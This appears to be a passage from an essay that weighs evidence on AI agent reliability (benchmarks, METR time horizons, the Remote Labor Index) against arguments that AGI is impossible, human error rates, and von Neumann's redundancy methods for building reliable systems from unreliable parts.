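| Robustness | Random tool faults, changed data formats and five rewordings of each instruction | Most models coped well with the faults and formats, but many did worse after a rewording |
| Predictability | Agents rated their confidence after each task | Confidence matched average success better in recent models, but on GAIA it became no better at separating successes from failures |
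| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules and judged the harm | The newest models broke the fewest rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The overall score lagged behind accuracy, and part of it rewards consistency even in failure. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five of its runs scores 1, while one that succeeds in four scores 0.36 and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times in five therefore becomes much more useful but scores lower on consistency.

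That weakens the headline result but doesn't fully account for it. If agents were inconsistent only at the edge of their ability, they should have become more consistent as models improved, because more of the same tasks would have been well within their ability. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency had improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and doesn't always use the same one. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability also improved less than their accuracy.

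The findings on confidence matter most for autonomy. An agent's confidence might match its success rate of about 80% without indicating which results are wrong, so a supervisor would have to check all of them. Agents have become better at identifying their failures on τ-bench, where the work is more structured, but some of the most recent models have become worse at this on GAIA. Both benchmarks are narrow, and Rabanser and colleagues tried only one harness on each, so other ways of running the same models might give different results.

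### Results on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, unlike much paid work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests do. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizon estimates on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. For the same models, the estimated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's ratios for the most capable models imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than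 extrapolations of METR's trend would predict.

The gap is probably real but smaller than Naam's largest figures. Those figures use an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September, which Naam took from a conversion of general benchmark scores, not from METR's own tests. In November METR measured 27 hours at only 50% success, though on harder tasks. Based on the curves in the table above, the matching 80% horizon would be about 2.5 to 9 hours, which is still 12 to 45 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some internal requests may also be impossible to complete. If a quarter were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 75% of them and so would have no 80% horizon.

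*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The Remote Labor Index is a broader test that gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

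The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, from 2.5% to 41.3%, so the early figure did not show a permanent limit of statistical models. But the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%, and the failure rate is what matters for unattended work. A client who delivered Fable 5.2's work without checking it would still deliver more substandard projects than good ones.

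## Whether approximate models can cope with complex environments

Some critics think the world is too complex for any computer model, so better scores would not change their minds. On this view, premise 3 doesn't need a figure for how often an AGI may fail, because no program could predict people and their surroundings well enough to take a person's place. The fullest defence of this view is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo.

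### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

The book's foreword gives a short version of the argument:

1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
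5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They apply this conclusion to every kind of software, including kinds nobody has invented yet. They think engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow.

A second argument is that the surroundings in which an AGI would have to act are also complex, so "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people at complex tasks in natural environments. This amounts to premise 3 with perfect reliability required.

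A complex system, in their sense, is more than a complicated one. Suppose a man phones his insurer about a burst pipe and a program answers.

- **The variables change.** The program is recording the address and the damage when the caller mentions that his mother is still in the flat and can't manage the stairs. Her safety now matters more than anything on the claim form, which has no field for it.
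- **There is no fixed distribution.** The program learned from last year's calls. This year there has been a flood, the law is different, and callers have picked up new ways of talking to machines.
- **History matters.** When the caller says "the same as last time", the meaning depends on a conversation in March.

The book's own example of failure is a machine that answers an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

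Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the formal side of the argument on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time in one case equals the average over many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the stake, while the median player has about 0.5% of the stake left.

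A learning algorithm minimizes its average error on the training examples. The standard guarantee that it will do well on new cases holds only if those cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic and never provide such a distribution, so good test results do not guarantee good performance in the future.

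They are right about the guarantee, but a system without one may still work. A non-ergodic process can even be easy to predict. If someone sets lamps at random to stay on or off forever, the process is non-ergodic, because half of the lamps are on but no single lamp is on half the time. Yet one look at a lamp is enough to predict its whole future. The gamble is also easy to learn, because a few hundred rounds reveal both multipliers and their odds.

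Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. Their argument therefore depends on how many recurring patterns the world contains, which a proof about ergodicity can't show. Conversations clearly contain some, since most people who call about a burst pipe want the same few things.

### Rapaport's objections

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, examined the premises one by one in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023).

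Rapaport disputes the second premise, saying that most AI researchers want to reproduce what intelligence does and don't mind how. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." There is also no generic brain to copy, and human abilities vary, so an AGI only has to fall within the human range.

The fourth premise needs a proof, and Rapaport finds none. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean mathematical impossibility, as in the halting problem, where logicians have proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will stop. But their evidence is that no known mathematics can fully model complex systems, that a solution would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg thought it would never come. This supports the claim that nobody knows how to model these systems,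 but doesn't prove that it is impossible. Rapaport adds that the textbook on complex systems they rely on calls such systems algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

Rapaport's most important objection is to the demand for exactness. Every model leaves things out, and people also act on partial models and inexact predictions. A balloonist who tracked every atom of gas would fly worse than one who watched the temperature. The book's own definition of AGI supports Rapaport, since it requires only that a machine cope with the world about as well as people do.

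Landgrebe and Smith argue against settling for approximations because the results "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport interprets this as a claim about computing time, but it makes more sense as a claim about forecasts, where a small error at the start grows until the prediction is worthless, as happens with the weather. But a system that keeps observing the world doesn't have to rely on an old forecast.

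### Feedback in place of prediction

Suppose a robot boat has to stay near the centre line of a channel. Currents increase its distance from the line by 10% a minute, and each minute a gust moves it about 1 metre in a random direction. If the boat starts on the line and never corrects its course, it will typically be about 660 metres off after an hour. (Both distances in metres are standard deviations.) No forecast could prevent this, because nobody can predict the gusts.

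Now give the boat a poor position sensor, with a typical error of 2 metres. Each minute the boat takes a reading and steers back by 0.6 of the distance shown:

new distance = 1.1 × old distance − 0.6 × (old distance + sensor error) + gust

Only 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 of the old distance now carries over into the new one, so past errors fade instead of growing. If v is the long-run variance of the distance, then v = 0.25v + 0.36 × 4 + 1, which gives v ≈ 3.25. Without predicting anything, the boat typically stays within about 1.8 metres of the line for as long as it runs, which is less than its sensor's error. The rule still works if the boat's model of the currents is badly wrong. If distances grow by 20% a minute instead of 10%, it keeps the boat to about 2 metres.

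The boat does have to take readings often. With the best possible correction every ten minutes, it is typically 7 metres off by the next reading, and with one every half hour, about 50 metres.

The distribution of gusts still matters when the boat has feedback. If the banks are 10 metres from the line, and the gusts and sensor errors follow a bell curve, the boat would be beyond a bank for about one minute in 64 years. If the gusts became twice as strong, that would rise to one minute every three or four days. Landgrebe and Smith's point about shifting distributions is much stronger here than their demand for exact prediction. A machine can cope with a changing world without forecasting it, but its reliability last year may be a poor guide to its reliability next year.

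The boat also has an advantage over the insurer's program because its designers knew what to measure. Nobody programmed the insurer's system to listen for a mother on the stairs. It would have to infer from general knowledge that she matters, and then ask about her. People manage conversations this way, checking what the other person meant instead of predicting the whole exchange. The agents in Rahman and colleagues' study fit the same pattern, since they recovered from mistakes far more often in software work, where tests and error messages act as sensors, than in computer use.

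### Landgrebe and Smith's later answers

The 2026 paper replies to two other objections. One, from physics, is that if the brain is a physical system, and a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, then a computer can simulate a brain. The premise about universal computers is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which Landgrebe and Smith call a conjecture that modern physics does not support. They add that even if it is true, a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of everything around them, which nobody could measure. They accept that the mind is entirely physical but argue that nobody can obtain the model needed to simulate it.

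This is a good answer to anyone who thinks physics guarantees an AGI. It doesn't answer Rapaport, who never asked for a simulated brain.

The paper also says that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. If so, intelligence doesn't require exact prediction, since people don't predict exactly. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that brains are not computers and respond adequately in some other way. But they would then need to explain why a program could not learn to do the same, and the impossibility of an exact model doesn't explain that.

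The second edition of the book, from 2025, offers a more promising reason. It adds material on practical intelligence, the unconscious skill that guides most of what people do. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that no relevant training data for it could ever exist. Text does capture very little of a nurse's manual skill, for example. But the claim that such data could never exist is harder to defend, because a robot that handles objects produces its own data, including from its mistakes.

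### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a different argument and offer a proof. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and that a human-like program may therefore exist, but they claim that nobody could find it by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

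They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of a situation s and a behaviour b, drawn from a distribution D. A situation is a string of n bits. For each situation, some set of behaviours Bₛ, out of all possible behaviours B, is what a person might do. Ingenia must find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, such that

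Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is how often a random choice would succeed, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, though no faster than some power of 1/n. If two of ten behaviours suit each situation, chance is 20%. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to be right only 20.01% of the time. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt and needs only a non-negligible probability of success.

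Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a power of n. (Like most such results, this relies on the standard but unproved assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.) The proof uses a puzzle already proved to be intractable. A solver receives bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some small, fast program gets every label right or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver is guaranteed that one of the two is true.

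Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the labelled strings several times and test each resulting program on fresh ones. If the best program beat chance, the first case would be true; otherwise, the second case would be. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately.

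### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D in two different ways. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they describe the task, but any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently in their proof. The proof needs the second meaning because the solver feeds Ingenia's method the puzzle's strings, which have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on those strings, and then there would be no contradiction.

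The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind, but it doesn't show that any particular one is hard to learn.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that programs can already learn. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, would lead to the conclusion that no program can feasibly learn to label the photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would imply that a program can't even learn to separate bright images from dark ones. These tasks are learnable because their data have structure that suits the learning method. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure, such as the rules that a chess player's moves obey.

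Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealized conditions make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, and that the real task must therefore be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that this doesn't follow, because they haven't proved that learning from an arbitrary distribution is never harder than learning from human data.

The proof might be repairable. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn the rule from examples. If people did this often enough, some human behaviour would be unlearnable. But people usually write down the intermediate steps, which makes learning easier, and the training data probably already contains programs for most such algorithms. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

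The closest thing to a reply from van Rooij and colleagues is a point Guerzhoy attributes to them, that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. That class is narrower than all conceivable distributions, but it still includes scrambled codes and strings that no person would produce, so the gap in the proof remains. Elsewhere, van Rooij and Guest repeat that AI systems are decoys and cannot scale.

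### What evidence from AI systems can test

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is a mathematical result about what happens as n grows, so no experiment can refute it. Experiments can, however, test their claim that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, a claim they extend to single abilities such as language. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, only a few of which would suit a given sentence. If it did no better than chance, its output would be gibberish. For written language, at least, current models far exceed the standard.

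Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated that kind of objection, saying that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. Stricter tests do often reveal odd failures, but if every success is taken to mean that the test was too easy, no result could count against the claim. Human-likeness is also the wrong measure for much of premise 3, because an employer who wants the accounts done correctly doesn't need them done in a human way.

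Landgrebe and Smith's main thesis is that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They acknowledge that an AGI would refute this thesis but that no number of failures could confirm it. They use the weaknesses of benchmarks only to undermine the case for AGI. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair on which the best systems scored near 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after checking 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and signs that several companies' models had memorized some of the solutions. Memorization makes scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes scores too low.

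Leading models scored about 23% on a successor benchmark, built partly from private code, when it was released. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks were also longer and harder, so the drop doesn't measure memorization alone.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail when they meet sequences of tokens that were not in their training data. Taken literally, this is false. GPT-5 could usually add up the long lists of numbers in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, and no training text can have contained those particular lists. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that addition follows strict rules, and that they meant situations whose rules nobody can write down.

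The Remote Labor Index is a better test of that version, because its freelance projects vary widely. An approximate model reached a success rate of 41.3%, which is hard to explain if such work requires exact models. But clients define these projects in advance and hand over the files, so the index hardly tests whether an agent would notice the mother on the stairs. Researchers could test that by having agents work for months in a job whose conditions keep changing, and comparing their failures with those of people in the same job.

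## The reply that people also make errors

The most common answer to the critics is that they hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Set out as an argument, it goes:

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. People make errors at substantial rates.
3. Therefore a system can make errors at substantial rates and still be generally intelligent.

This argument applies Turing's plea for "fair play" to error rates. It is valid, and hardly anyone denies that people are generally intelligent, so the dispute is about the second premise. People plainly make many small errors, but it is harder to settle whether they often make serious ones.

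### How often people err

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) puts the usual error rate at 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial steps, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code. Panko's website, which compiles studies of human error, gives a rate of about 1.5% for five-digit multiplication. The table adds four more rates, the first from an earlier paper, *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008).

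| Task | Errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, or pointing to a spreadsheet cell | 0.2% to 0.5% of actions | Studies of writing, programming and spreadsheets |
| Writing program code | 1.9% of lines | More than 6,000 code inspections in industry |
| Writing program code at Cisco | 3.2% of lines | 2,500 code inspections |
| Filling in a spreadsheet | 3.9% of cells | 14 laboratory studies of 967 people working alone |

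Code inspectors can count only the errors they find, and they miss many, so the true rates for code were probably higher.

In human reliability analysis, engineers who assess factories and nuclear plants start from a normal error rate for a task and multiply it to allow for stress and inexperience. In a 1983 table by Swain and Guttman, which Panko reproduces, moderately high stress doubles the error rate of an experienced worker who is following a written procedure. For a novice who has to diagnose a problem, it multiplies the rate by ten. Very low stress also doubles the rate, presumably because bored people stop paying attention. Typical error rates in this field, which are rough averages from twentieth-century industry, range from one in 10,000 for the simplest possible task to one in ten for a complicated, unfamiliar one.

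More recently, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote short puzzles for *Humanity's First Exam* that people should find easy but that at least one leading AI model had got wrong. In one, the task is to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Four people tried each of 315 puzzles with pen and paper, and 80.3% of their 1,260 answers were right. A reviewer attributed nearly all the wrong answers to mistakes by the person rather than flaws in the puzzle. Three of the four people asked about an event that never happened named a real treaty, which critics would call a hallucination if a language model did it.

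Human errors also accumulate. Panko uses the same multiplication as LeCun. Someone who gets 98% of formulas right has an 18% chance of making at least one error in a spreadsheet with ten formulas, and an 87% chance in one with a hundred. Real spreadsheets fit this prediction. Intensive inspections of 85 of them, mostly by commercial auditors, found errors in 94%. The sample may not be typical, since a firm is more likely to pay for an audit if it already has doubts. Even so, people have general intelligence although their errors accumulate over many steps, so accumulating errors are not enough to rule it out.

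### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

*Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposing case that people hardly ever fail when it really matters. The United States has about one road death for every 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, or a reliability of 99.99999999% (ten nines). (The post gives eleven, and its figures for airline pilots and military firearms also have one nine too many.) The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which changes the estimate slightly, to one in 9 billion.

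The post makes similar estimates for other dangerous work. About one cosmetic operation in 300,000 kills a healthy patient. If the surgeon has 200 chances to make a fatal error in each operation, that is one fatal error in 60 million chances.

The post compared drivers with the AI of its time. The best image models read about 99.9% of handwritten digits correctly, and Redwood Research, which was studying worst-case failures, had reached about 99.997% reliability with a text generator. On those figures, drivers were around five orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good model. The comparison predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how large the gap is now. But the post's explanation still applies. Benchmarks measure average performance, while driving and surgery require the worst failures to be rare.

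### Objections to the estimate

One objection from readers of the post was that nobody makes 100 life-or-death decisions a mile. Drivers make many decisions, but they can correct most of the bad ones with the next decision. This is a serious problem for the estimate, because the number of nines depends on what counts as a decision. The death rate per mile is measured, but the figure of 100 decisions is a guess. If only one decision in a thousand could kill someone, the same death rate means one fatal error in 10 million critical decisions, which is seven nines instead of ten.

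The same reader pointed out that the death rate includes drunk, tired and texting drivers, so an alert driver does much better than the average. A machine would then have to meet a higher standard. Another reader answered that the machine should be compared with the drivers it would replace.

Other readers gave much of the credit to engineers, who for a century have designed roads and cars so that human mistakes do less damage. According to one comment, drivers in tests steered more precisely with a joystick than with a steering wheel but crashed more, because they could more easily make an extreme movement by accident. Surgery is far less deadly than it once was because of better tools, procedures and training. There is also a selection effect. Where people could not meet a strict standard, the job either doesn't exist or has a looser one.

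One commenter replied that the source of the reliability doesn't matter. If people reach it with the help of training and procedures that an AI can't use, they are still the better choice for the job. This is a good argument about whom to employ today, but a weak one about what intelligence requires, because some of the reliability comes from seat belts and crash barriers. An AI might also learn to use the same procedures, or engineers might design others to suit it.

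A third objection was that misreading a digit is not comparable to causing a death. A digit reader has to give an answer, whereas a driver who sees something strange ahead can slow down. A fair comparison would set human misreadings against machine misreadings, or deaths against deaths. One reader guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines on digits if they could decline to classify the most confusing 0.2%, but another doubted that anyone knew how to make a network do that reliably. Replying to a related comment, alyssavance said that 99.9% is practically perfect for some tasks and hopeless for operating heavy machinery, and that most AI research was designed for the first kind of task. The three objections undermine the figure of ten nines but not this point.

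### How frequent errors and rare disasters fit together

The two sides are counting different things. Panko's rates are for errors of any kind, while the road deaths are errors that nobody corrected in time and that did serious harm. The two rates are related roughly as follows:

rate of serious failures = rate of errors × share left uncorrected × share of those that do serious harm

Aviation has data on both crew errors and accidents. Helmreich (2000), in *On error management*, reports that observers in the cockpit on more than 3,500 ordinary airline flights saw an average of two errors per flight. The crews had no punishment to fear, as the Flight Safety Foundation (2005) explains, but they may still have been more careful than usual while being watched. The airline association IATA (2026) counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025. These figures imply about 11 million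 crew errors for every fatal accident. The audits are much older than the accident figures, but IATA's rate for 2012 to 2016 would still give 7 million. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, start from the premise that crews make errors every day and that what matters is how they manage them.

Driving shows the steps in between. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) describes how researchers used cameras and sensors in cars to record 241 drivers over about 2 million miles. The first row of the table is based on assumptions of 100 decisions a mile and an error rate of 1%, the bottom of Panko's range. The last row uses the national death rate for 2025.

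| Event | Average distance between events |
|---|---|
| Error of any kind (assumed) | 1 mile |
| Incident that needed a mild evasive manoeuvre | 240 miles |
| Near-crash that needed a severe one | 2,600 miles |
| Crash, including contact with a kerb | 24,000 miles |
| Crash reported to the police | 133,000 miles |
| Death | 91 million miles |

On these figures, a driver can get one decision in a hundred wrong and still make only one fatal error in 9 billion decisions. About one error in 240 leads to an incident, one incident in a hundred is a crash, and about one crash in 3,700 kills someone. Together, these rates give roughly one death per 90 million errors, although no single step reduces the risk by more than a factor of a few thousand. The result is approximate because other drivers caused some of the incidents. Much of the protection in the early steps comes from the driver, while the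 last step depends more on car design and the low speed of many crashes.

An agent's error rate per step is therefore poor evidence for either side. The software agents in Rahman and colleagues' study made errors on 3% of the steps that followed a correct one, which is within the human range. That rate doesn't show whether they can work alone, because it leaves out how many of their errors they would correct and how much damage the rest would do.

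### Serious work where people are unreliable

People recover from some kinds of error better than others. Psychologists distinguish slips and lapses, in which people fail to do what they intended, from mistakes, in which the plan itself was wrong. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* defines a mistake as a deviation from an appropriate route towards a goal. Panko roughly estimates that people detect 85% to 99% of slips and lapses in spreadsheets, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost no errors in a spreadsheet's overall design, such as a forgotten cost.

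People can drive very safely and still leave errors in 94% of audited spreadsheets, some of which must have mattered a great deal to the firms that used them. Part of the reason is that drivers see at once when they drift out of lane, while a spreadsheet with a forgotten cost looks the same as a correct one and can stay wrong for years.

Medicine is a more serious example. Helmreich cites an estimate by the US Institute of Medicine that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Even the lower figure is higher than the number of US road deaths in 2025, which was under 37,000. Helmreich contrasts medicine with aviation, where accidents are highly visible and investigators publish what went wrong. At the time, medicine had no standard way to investigate errors or share the lessons.

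So alyssavance is right about driving and flying, but "people are extremely reliable in serious matters" is too general. People are reliable where errors are noticed quickly and where institutions have spent decades learning from accidents. The AI agents in Rahman and colleagues' study also recovered more often when tests exposed their errors. A sceptic who requires an AGI to match human reliability of 99.999% has to specify which human task the figure describes.

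### Whether models err in the way people do

The reply succeeds against the strong claim. If people are generally intelligent and get 1% to 5% of their steps wrong, an error rate of that size can't by itself rule out general intelligence. But the reply doesn't show that a machine with the same error rate could take over a person's job. As one comment on the 2022 post put it, everyday jobs have evolved around the mistakes that people tend to make. If a machine made as many mistakes but of different kinds, the safeguards in those jobs could miss them.

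People and models make mistakes that are alike in some ways. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The wrong answers came from more than 1,700 people and two open models, one of which ran at three levels of reasoning effort. For each wrong answer, a language model suggested small edits to a program for the correct rule, and the researchers kept the edited programs that reproduced the answer exactly. These programs accounted for about half of the human errors and between 51% and 63% of each model's.

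In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. People's most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Picking the wrong feature in this way was the most common type of error for both people and models. Both also tended to settle on rules that were simpler than the correct one, and the models did so more at lower reasoning effort. A classifier did little better than chance at telling human errors from those of the two most accurate model configurations.

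But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. People's success rates correlated with those of each model configuration at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four configurations were the same model at different levels of effort, so the second range probably overstates how similar different models are.

Kelly and colleagues found a sharper difference, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types of puzzle. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The size of the correlation is uncertain because the researchers selected puzzles that some model failed and scored people and models on partly different sets.

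The five leading models were more accurate than the people. They got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, while the people got 90.8% on the puzzles that stayed in the final test, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped every puzzle that two or more of the four people failed. The same models scored lower, from 80.5% to 92.4%, on a stricter measure that counts a puzzle only if all four attempts at all four versions are correct. But nobody asked the people to answer each puzzle sixteen times. Someone with a 90.8% chance of being right each time, and independent errors, would get all sixteen right only 21% of the time. Human errors are probably not independent, so the real figure could be much higher. Without that figure, the strict score can't show that models are less consistent than people.

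Three things about AI errors matter for anyone who has to guard against them.

**Detectability.** A supervisor can catch an error only if something looks wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who judged the output of language models relied heavily on its length, formality and number of citations, and that fluent writing could hide factual errors. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 40% of the failures were near misses, such as a count off by one. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Other AI errors are easier to spot than human ones. In *ARCANA* (2026), a test that also uses grid puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro drew a tower of cups with its upper part shifted one column to the right. People also make off-by-one errors, but they rarely shift half of a picture, because the result looks obviously wrong.

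Different models have different weaknesses. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku was more prone to logical errors than the other models it compared, and Mixtral 8x22B to computational errors. But rival models can also fail on the same question. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 15 of 18 models, from three companies, failed the same version of one spatial puzzle. Together the 18 models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three versions wrong only 11 times in total. Some overlap is expected, because the test includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People also share weaknesses, as the three who named the same kind of treaty show, but a company's thousand employees differ from one another more than a thousand copies of one model would.

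**Predictability.** Researchers have studied human error for over a century. By the 1980s, Panko says, they had found nearly identical error rates in different fields for tasks of similar mental complexity. An engineer can look up the base rate for a task, adjust it for stress, and get a usable estimate. People can't estimate a model's error rate by judging how hard a task looks. The puzzles that all four people solved were no easier for the models than those that only three solved. Model error rates also change with each release. On the strict score, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7% of the puzzles and Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. With such rapid progress, a table of AI error rates like Swain and Guttman's would be out of date within months.

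## Building reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers often have to build systems from components whose errors they can't remove. The standard remedy is redundancy, which means giving the same job to several components so that the system still works when some of them fail. If redundancy works for language models, a system could be far more reliable than any model in it, and it could complete long tasks even if the models' error rates proved hard to reduce.

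### Majority voting

Suppose three components each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, their errors are independent, and the system adopts the majority's answer. The system is wrong only when at least two components are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So three components that each fail 10% of the time make a system that fails 2.8% of the time. With five components, at least three must be wrong:

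10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five components are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote fails 0.86% of the time. With seven components, the failure rate is 0.27%. Each additional pair cuts it by roughly 70%. But if there are only two possible answers and each component is wrong 60% of the time, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer the components tend to give.

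### When the voters fail too

These figures hold only if whatever counts the votes never fails. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician von Neumann (1952) described machines in which every part can fail, including the vote counters. The lectures were published in 1956.

The basic part is a gate with three inputs that outputs whatever at least two of them carry. It malfunctions with probability ε and then outputs the opposite. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, as in the example of three components. The output is wrong if the majority is right and the gate malfunctions, or if the majority is wrong and the gate works. Its error rate is therefore

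η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

In a long computation, the outputs of one stage become the inputs of the next, so this formula applies over and over. The error rate settles where η′ = η. One solution is η = ½, where the output is pure noise. Dividing out that solution leaves a quadratic equation:

(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0

η = ½ × [1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))]

The square root is real only if 6ε is at most 1. If the gates fail less than one time in six, the error rate settles at the smaller root, which is slightly above ε. This root is 1.03% when gates fail 1% of the time and 10.7% when they fail 8% of the time. If the gates fail more than one time in six, each stage adds more errors than the vote removes. With ε = 20% and inputs that are wrong 10% of the time, the error rate rises to 22%, 27% and 31% over the first three stages and eventually approaches 50%.

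The one-in-six limit applies to the most favourable case, where all three inputs are independent copies of the same signal. Most gates in a real machine combine different signals. Von Neumann's full construction handles those, but it needs gates that fail less than 0.73% of the time. It also triples in size with each extra stage of computation, which von Neumann called impractical, and its output can't be more reliable than its last gate.

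A second design avoids that limit by sending every signal along a bundle of wires. The signal counts as "on" if at least 93% of the wires are on and as "off" if at most 7% are. Restoring stages shuffle the wires and combine them in small groups, which pushes a drifting bundle back towards all on or all off. The chance of a malfunction falls roughly exponentially as the bundles get thicker, as long as each part fails less than about 1.07% of the time.

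Von Neumann gave the example of a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, meant to run for eight hours, or about 14 trillion tube operations, between errors. If each part failed once in 200 operations, the designer would need about 14,000 copies of everything. Using 25% more copies would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

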